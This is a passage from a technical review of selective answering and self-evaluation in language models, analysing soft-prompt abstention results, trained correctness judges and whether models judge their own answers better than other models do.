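| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 30.9 / 67.7 / 1.4 | 23.0 / 69.6 / 7.4 | 14.7 / 72.7 / 12.7 | 31.3 / 65.9 / 2.8 |
| Gemma, WebQuestions | 55.0 / 40.0 / 5.0 | 54.0 / 39.7 / 6.3 | 52.0 / 45.3 / 2.7 | 56.0 / 37.3 / 6.7 |
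| Gemma, MedHallu | 29.0 / 62.0 / 9.0 | 26.7 / 66.7 / 6.7 | 13.7 / 61.7 / 24.7 | 29.7 / 57.7 / 12.7 |
| Gemma, SimpleQA | 9.0 / 87.2 / 3.8 | 8.3 / 85.0 / 6.7 | 9.0 / 80.7 / 10.3 | 10.3 / 86.3 / 3.3 |
| Llama, HaluEval | 34.0 / 59.7 / 6.3 | 35.7 / 60.0 / 4.3 | 32.0 / 50.3 / 17.7 | 38.0 / 60.7 / 1.3 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 22.1 / 76.5 / 1.4 | 20.7 / 73.3 / 6.0 | 12.7 / 82.3 / 5.0 | 24.9 / 71.4 / 3.7 |
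| Llama, WebQuestions | 45.0 / 52.0 / 3.0 | 45.7 / 48.0 / 6.3 | 50.3 / 40.7 / 9.0 | 51.7 / 41.3 / 7.0 |
| Llama, MedHallu | 22.0 / 67.3 / 10.7 | 15.3 / 47.3 / 37.3 | 27.7 / 65.0 / 7.3 | 19.0 / 64.3 / 16.7 |
| Llama, SimpleQA | 6.7 / 90.7 / 2.7 | 5.7 / 91.0 / 3.3 | 4.7 / 86.3 / 9.0 | 7.3 / 92.0 / 0.7 |

Siddiqui and colleagues rank the methods by an F-score, calculated from the numbers of right, wrong and abstaining replies:

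F = 2 × right ÷ (2 × right + 2 × wrong + abstaining)

RCSP has the highest F-score in nine of the ten rows. The exception is Llama on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, where RCSP comes fourth of five.

However, guessing can raise this score even when the guess is more likely to be wrong than right. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the guess's chance of being right to the numerator, so it raises F whenever that chance exceeds F ÷ 2. For Gemma on SimpleQA, where F is about 10%, that threshold is about 5%. Judging by Llama's percentages on SimpleQA, RCSP turned six abstentions per 300 questions into two more right answers and four more wrong ones, and its F-score rose from 6.8% to 7.4%. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns nothing, RCSP is best in six rows instead of nine. On Llama's MedHallu answers,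 it then ties for last place with using no prompt at all, and the written "I don't know" instruction comes first.

On average across the ten rows, RCSP lowers the share of wrong answers by 2.9 points compared with no prompt. The share of right answers rises by 1.6 points and abstention by 1.4, so slightly more than half of the reduction comes from answering correctly more often.

Most of the differences are also small relative to the number of questions. On TruthfulQA's 217 test questions, Gemma gained one right answer, from 67 to 68. Siddiqui and colleagues report 500 questions for each of the other datasets, but most of the percentages fit a total of 300. Gemma's SimpleQA result without a prompt fits 500 and its RCSP result fits 300, so the two results may come from different sets of questions. The clearest gain is Llama's on WebQuestions, where right answers rose by 6.7 percentage points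 and wrong ones fell by 10.7, though Plan-and-Solve did almost as well without training.

As in the ASPIRE experiments, the written prompts are weak baselines because the models were not trained to follow instructions. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a threshold on likelihood or P(True). That comparison would show whether the trained prompt makes the model decline the right questions.

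### General caution or knowledge of its own errors

RCSP takes its false answers from datasets, whereas ASPIRE trains its judge on the model's own mistakes. HaluEval's false answers are plausible errors that were generated and then filtered, and TruthfulQA's reflect common misconceptions. Gemma and Llama therefore train on the same false answers, including some that neither would give. Even if Gemma already answers "Vitamin K", the triple rewards it for saying "I don't know". *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes other work that takes a more targeted approach, in which developers check which questions a model answers correctly and train it to refuse the rest.

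RCSP might still learn selective abstention indirectly. A soft prompt adds little knowledge, so training can easily make "Vitamin K" more likely only if the model already encodes that answer. If it doesn't, making "I don't know" more likely is an easier way to lower the loss. The prompt could then learn to make the model decline when it is uncertain, even though no label identifies the questions the model gets wrong.

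The results give little sign of this. Both models made the fewest errors on WebQuestions and the most on SimpleQA, yet with RCSP they abstained more on WebQuestions than on SimpleQA (6.7% compared with 3.3% for Gemma, and 7.0% compared with 0.7% for Llama). The prompts didn't make the models uniformly more cautious either, since abstention fell in three of the ten rows. Training may have made the models more likely to abstain on certain kinds of question. Both abstained most on medical questions, but they did so without the prompt too.

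A direct test would check how the model answers, without the soft prompt, each question it declines with the prompt. With RCSP, Llama declined about 21 of 300 WebQuestions. Without it, 54% of the answers Llama gave were wrong, so declining 21 questions at random would withhold about 11 wrong answers. A prompt that made Llama decline mainly the questions it gets wrong would withhold closer to 21. Siddiqui and colleagues report only totals, which don't show which of these happened. The difference matters because models can decline questions they are able to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that adding an option to abstain can cause this, while the model's middle layers still hold the correct answer.

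A prompt could pass that test by learning which questions are hard for any model. The two-model comparison that Kadavath and colleagues used for P(IK) would help rule this out. If Llama's prompt responds to Llama's errors, it should make Llama decline questions that only Gemma answers correctly more often than questions that only Llama answers correctly. Because there are so few abstentions, this comparison would need many more questions than Siddiqui and colleagues used.

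In a stricter version that used LoRA adapters instead of soft prompts, Moon trained one adapter to abstain using labels based on the model's own recalibrated P(True), and a control adapter using another model's labels. On OLMo 3 7B, the model's own labels gave no detectable advantage, and Moon calls what the adapter learned "a difficulty prior rather than self-knowledge". On Qwen2.5-7B, they gave a small advantage in a single training run. So training on a model's own errors can teach it something specific to that model, but does not always. The learned abstention was also fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the OLMo adapter's coverage at a threshold of 75% from 1% to over 93%.

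A developer with access to token probabilities could also rank the original model's answers by how likely the RCSP-prompted model is to reply "I don't know". This ranking would give an AUROC to compare with those of other judges and restore an adjustable threshold, but it would require processing the question a second time.

### Training for the trade-off itself

RCSP's loss has no term for coverage, so its developers can influence how often the model declines only through the weights and the schedule. In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) build selective prediction into fine-tuning and optimize performance on the questions the model answers, to balance coverage against usefulness. They report better abstention than standard baselines, with high accuracy, on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and MedConceptsQA. Siddiqui and colleagues tested on none of these datasets, so the results don't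 show which method is better at declining.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the area under the risk-coverage curve as a training reward, which teaches the model to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The operator still gets a confidence score and can adjust the threshold for declining. In a simulated medical task, this was the only method tested that reached the target accuracy while answering a reasonable share of questions. But the area summarizes all coverage levels, so improving it may not improve coverage at the error rate an operator needs, and coverage can be very low when that rate is strict.

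## What the learned judge has learned

The adapter that Moon trained on OLMo 3 7B had learned which questions are hard in general, not which ones its own model gets wrong. The same could be true of ASPIRE's second prompt, because a rise in AUROC doesn't show what information produced it. The reason Chen and colleagues gave for using soft prompts suggests a different explanation, in which training finds a prompt that draws out the model's own ability to evaluate its answers. This explanation takes three premises:

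1. The frozen model already represents whether its answer is right.
2. A written question fails to bring this information out.
3. The soft prompt brings it out, and does not learn to judge answers by some other means.

The ASPIRE experiments are direct evidence only that the written question fails, and only for OPT and GPT-2. Newer models vary widely in how well they judge their own answers when prompted. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how well P(True) ranks models' own responses to MMLU questions. Llama 3 70B had an AUROC of 58.4%, and training it on its own labelled responses with a LoRA adapter raised this to 78.8%. Qwen3-32B reached 86.1% without training, which left much less room for improvement.

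### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a trained judge gives "Vitamin C" a low score on the blood-clotting question. If the soft prompt draws out self-knowledge, the score is low because something in the model's states marks its own answer as doubtful. If the prompt has learned question difficulty, the score is low because the model often fails on medical questions, and "Vitamin K" would have got the same score. If the prompt has turned the model into a general checker, the score is low because the model associates blood clotting with vitamin K, and the answer conflicts with that no matter who wrote it. General checking also relies on information stored in the frozen model, but this isn't self-knowledge because the information is about vitamins.

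| Explanation | On a new dataset | On another model's answers | On two answers to one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | ranking carries over | worse than on its own model's answers | right answer scores higher |
| Question difficulty | ranking weakens if the kinds of question change | good if both models find the same questions hard | both answers score the same |
| General checking | ranking carries over if the judge knows the subject | about as good as on its own model's answers | right answer scores higher |

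Comparing a judge's scores for two answers to the same question shows whether it relies only on difficulty, which is the same for both. Having it judge another model's answers helps separate self-knowledge from general checking. If self-knowledge matters, a model should judge its own answers better than an equally capable model with the same training does. If checking matters, the more knowledgeable model should judge better, whichever model wrote the answers. Testing on a new dataset is weaker evidence, because a general checker can fail there just because it doesn't know the subject. A judge may also combine difficulty, self-knowledge and checking.

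### "This answer is right" and "I usually get this right"

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two targets for a confidence score. Response calibration compares the score with whether one answer is right. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, the share of its answers that would be right if it answered many times.

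Suppose a model answers the vitamin question with "Vitamin K" 70% of the time and "Vitamin C" 30% of the time. The table compares a score based on the question with one based on the answer. The last two columns give the mean squared error against each target.

| Score | "Vitamin K" | "Vitamin C" | Error: this answer | Error: expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I usually get this right" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 |
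| "This answer is right" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.15 |

The question-based score is perfect as an estimate of capability but can't tell the two answers apart. Its error of 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, the variance of correctness. Yang and colleagues prove the general relation for a score that is fixed for each question:

expected error on single answers = error on expected accuracy + variance of correctness

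A score that ignores the answer can't remove the variance term, but it can still have a high AUROC when every answer comes from a different question. Suppose a model gets half its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and each answer's score is the rate for its question. Then 90% of right answers come from the easier half and 90% of wrong ones from the harder half. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer scores higher in 81% of pairs and ties in 18%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Chen and colleagues tested ASPIRE on one answer per question, so its AUROC alone can't rule out question difficulty as the explanation.

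ASPIRE's training loss makes question difficulty a less likely explanation. The loss weights the right and wrong answers to each question equally, so learning only how hard each question is would not reduce it.

This causes problems when the judge ranks answers to different questions. Suppose some feature appears in 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A judge that uses only this feature and minimizes ASPIRE's loss gives an answer with the feature a score of 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. But the answer's chance of being right is 95% if the model gets 90% of such questions right, and 18% if it gets 10% right. Likelihood may supply some of the missing information, since models tend to assign higher likelihood to their answers on questions they usually get right. That may partly explain why combining likelihood with the learned judgement beat either alone in all 18 of Chen and colleagues'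 cases.

The held-out fifth of ASPIRE's training questions could be used to test how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones without relying on question difficulty. Each question can have ten labelled answers, so AUROC could be calculated only over pairs of answers to the same question. In a similar test of PaLM-2, which was prompted with a written question to judge its answers, the answer with the highest pointwise score was right more often than the one with the highest normalised likelihood.

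Xiao and colleagues come closest to measuring the two contributions in trained judges. They trained LoRA judges on about 10,000 labelled responses to MMLU questions from each answering model, then tested them on about 3,500 more. One version of each judge read only the question, and another also read the response. The table gives the AUROC.

| Judge | Model that answered | Question only | Question and response |
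|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 75.3% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 74.7% | 78.8% |

When models judged themselves, the question alone provided 78% to 86% of the judge's improvement over chance, so question difficulty accounts for much of these judges' success. The share is probably smaller in ASPIRE, whose loss doesn't reward judging difficulty and whose judges each worked within one dataset. MMLU, by contrast, covers 57 subjects, and a judge can gain a lot by learning which ones a model is bad at.

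The responses averaged about 200 tokens, and the judges used the wording as well as the content. In a further test, adding only the letter of the chosen option to the question raised accuracy at predicting correctness by four points. Adding the rest of the response raised it again. The wording can include clues such as "I believe the answer is 4", but ASPIRE's answers of a few words are too short to include many.

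### Can a model judge itself better than another model can?

The same experiment tests self-knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B judged both large models' responses better than Llama 3 70B did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it also answers more MMLU questions correctly.

Averaging over each pair of models cancels out such differences in general strength. When the models see the response, their average AUROC is lower for their own answers than for each other's, by 1.4 points in the smaller pair and 1.7 in the larger. When they see only the question, it is about one point higher for their own answers in both pairs. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that models judge their own answers better in either setting.

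LoRA training might have hidden an advantage that models originally had in judging their own responses, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five models without that training, each judging the responses of all five. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's responses. Its AUROC was 79.4% on its own responses and between 81.9% and 84.4% on the others'. Mistral 7B was the worst of the five judges on its own responses. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues' trained Mistral judge outperformed Llama 2 7B on Llama's answers.

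The probabilities a model gave the tokens in its answer are private information, because another model can't tell them from the text alone. ASPIRE's selection score includes these probabilities, so it depends on which model answered, even if the soft prompts only taught the model to check answers in general.

### Predicting behaviour and predicting correctness

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found a large self-advantage on a different task. They asked models to predict properties of what they would write in reply to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The models had to predict without first writing the reply or any reasoning. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the first model's behaviour. They tested both on six datasets not used in this training.

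Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap in predicting Llama, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

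In another experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. This training included no questions about predicted behaviour. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not simply memorized facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then computes the requested property. This speculative account could reconcile their results with those of Xiao and colleagues. Simulation can reveal what the model would answer but not whether the answer is true, because, as they point out, correctness depends on facts about the world that the model can't access directly. A judge that reads the finished answer has even less use for simulation, because it already has the reply. Yang and colleagues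 similarly note that once an answer exists, the chance that it is correct no longer depends on which model wrote it, whereas expected accuracy on a question depends on which model answers.

Self-knowledge should therefore help more with predicting success from the question alone, as P(IK) does, than with judging a given answer. The small self-advantage that Kadavath and colleagues found for P(IK) fits this prediction. Xiao and colleagues' question-only results lean the same way, but only by about a point. Their models' responses may have been too long to simulate. Binder and colleagues' models failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review.

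Some short predictions about behaviour also show no self-advantage. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure from the user 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues called for a more systematic test of whether models know what they know. Xiao and colleagues have since run one on open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and their results count against models having privileged knowledge of whether their answers are correct. They consider it an open question whether models have privileged access to other things, such as their own preferences.

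### Training on many models' records

If judging correctness is mostly general checking, answers from other models should be useful training data. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training one Qwen3-8B judge on responses from eight models, with the name of the answering model in each prompt. They compared it with Qwen3-8B judges each trained on a single model's responses. The table gives the AUROC on MMLU.

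| Model that answered | Judge trained on that model | Judge trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 85.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 87.6% | 87.7% |

The general judge's AUROC was 4.1 points higher on average across the eight models. Adding other models' responses to the training data helped even on Qwen3-8B's own responses. In a selective answering test, the system answered 10.8% more questions at a 5% error rate with the general judge than with the single-model judge, and 30% more than with Llama 3 70B's own confidence.

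The general judge depended little on being told which model it was judging. In a version that read only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name lowered AUROC from 85.2% to 84.7%, still well above a single-model judge's 81.0%. Accuracy fell more, from 78.9% to 76.3%, so the name does help the judge decide whether an answer is more likely right than wrong.

More data may explain part of the gain. The researchers trained the general judge on as many examples as all eight single-model judges combined. Those examples also included several answers to each question, some right and some wrong, which should encourage a judge to use the answer and not just the question. Adding the chosen option to the question did raise the general judge's accuracy by seven points, compared with four for the single-model judge. ASPIRE gets a similar variety from one model by generating ten answers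 per question.

The general judge's ranking of answers also carried over to a new dataset. Trained only on MMLU, it had an AUROC of 89.6% on TriviaQA, compared with 89.5% for a judge trained on TriviaQA and 83.9% for untrained P(True). A judge that had learned only which MMLU subjects are hard would be unlikely to rank TriviaQA answers this well. Calibration did not carry over. The general judge's calibration error was 10.5%, compared with 2.3% for the TriviaQA judge, though recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 3.1%.

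This transfer is better than P(IK)'s and is consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that a judge that reads the answer can handle unfamiliar subjects. But Qwen3-8B has far more knowledge to check answers with than the models in the ASPIRE experiments, so the judge for a model like OPT-2.7B might transfer much less well.

### What a soft prompt can make a fixed model do

Theory offers another way to ask whether a soft prompt brings out an ability or teaches a new one. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analysed prefix-tuning, which places learned vectors before the input at every layer of a fixed transformer. Suppose there is one learned vector, and a later position gives it a share α of its attention. Within that layer,

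new attention to token j = (1 − α) × original attention to token j

new output = (1 − α) × original output + α × v

where v is a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the question. If the position originally gave "blood" 0.6 of its attention, "clotting" 0.3 and "vitamin" 0.1, and the learned vector takes half, the shares become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The prefix has drawn attention away from all three tokens but can't make "clotting" matter more than "blood".

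Petrov and colleagues tested the implications of this on small transformers that process lists of digits. They took a model trained to sort digits in ascending order and tried to teach it descending order. It reached 85% accuracy when they fine-tuned all its weights, but 0% when they trained only a prefix. When a model had already learned both orders and two kinds of addition, a trained prefix was enough to make it perform any one of the four tasks with at least 90% accuracy.

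Prefixes could also combine skills. On a larger model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix reached 93% accuracy on sorting the digits and adding one to each, which the model had learned only as separate tasks. It reached 1% on counting how often each digit appears, which needed a new skill. In a smaller model, a LoRA adapter reached 92% on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

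The limit on attention applies only within one layer. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix can alter attention in the next layer by changing that layer's input. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes substantially changed the attention patterns of real language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. ASPIRE is also limited in that it learns vectors only at the embeddings, which *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found worked significantly worse than learning them at every layer.

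Petrov and colleagues also say their results don't necessarily apply to soft prompts placed after the input, such as ASPIRE's judging prompt. In the formula above, v is the same for every question, but the state at the end of the judging prompt varies. Training can also make the vectors attend to particular parts of the answer, within the limits set by the model's fixed weights. It is still not known whether soft prompts are more powerful after the input than before it.

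Even if the limits did apply, they wouldn't show that ASPIRE draws out self-knowledge. A judging prompt could produce a general checker by combining two skills the model already has, recalling a fact and comparing it with an answer, much as the prefix combined sorting with addition.

A control from *Probing via Prompting* could at least show whether the prompt depends on those abilities. A learned prefix worked well on a trained GPT-2 model, but on one with random weights it did barely better than always choosing the most common label. If ASPIRE's second prompt also failed on a randomly initialised OPT model, the judgement would have to rely on what OPT learned in pretraining. Both self-knowledge and a general ability to check answers would be consistent with that result. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues could train judging prompts for OPT-2.7B and GPT2-XL on the same labelled answers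 from OPT-2.7B, then repeat this with GPT2-XL's answers. They could then see whether each model has an advantage in judging its own answers.
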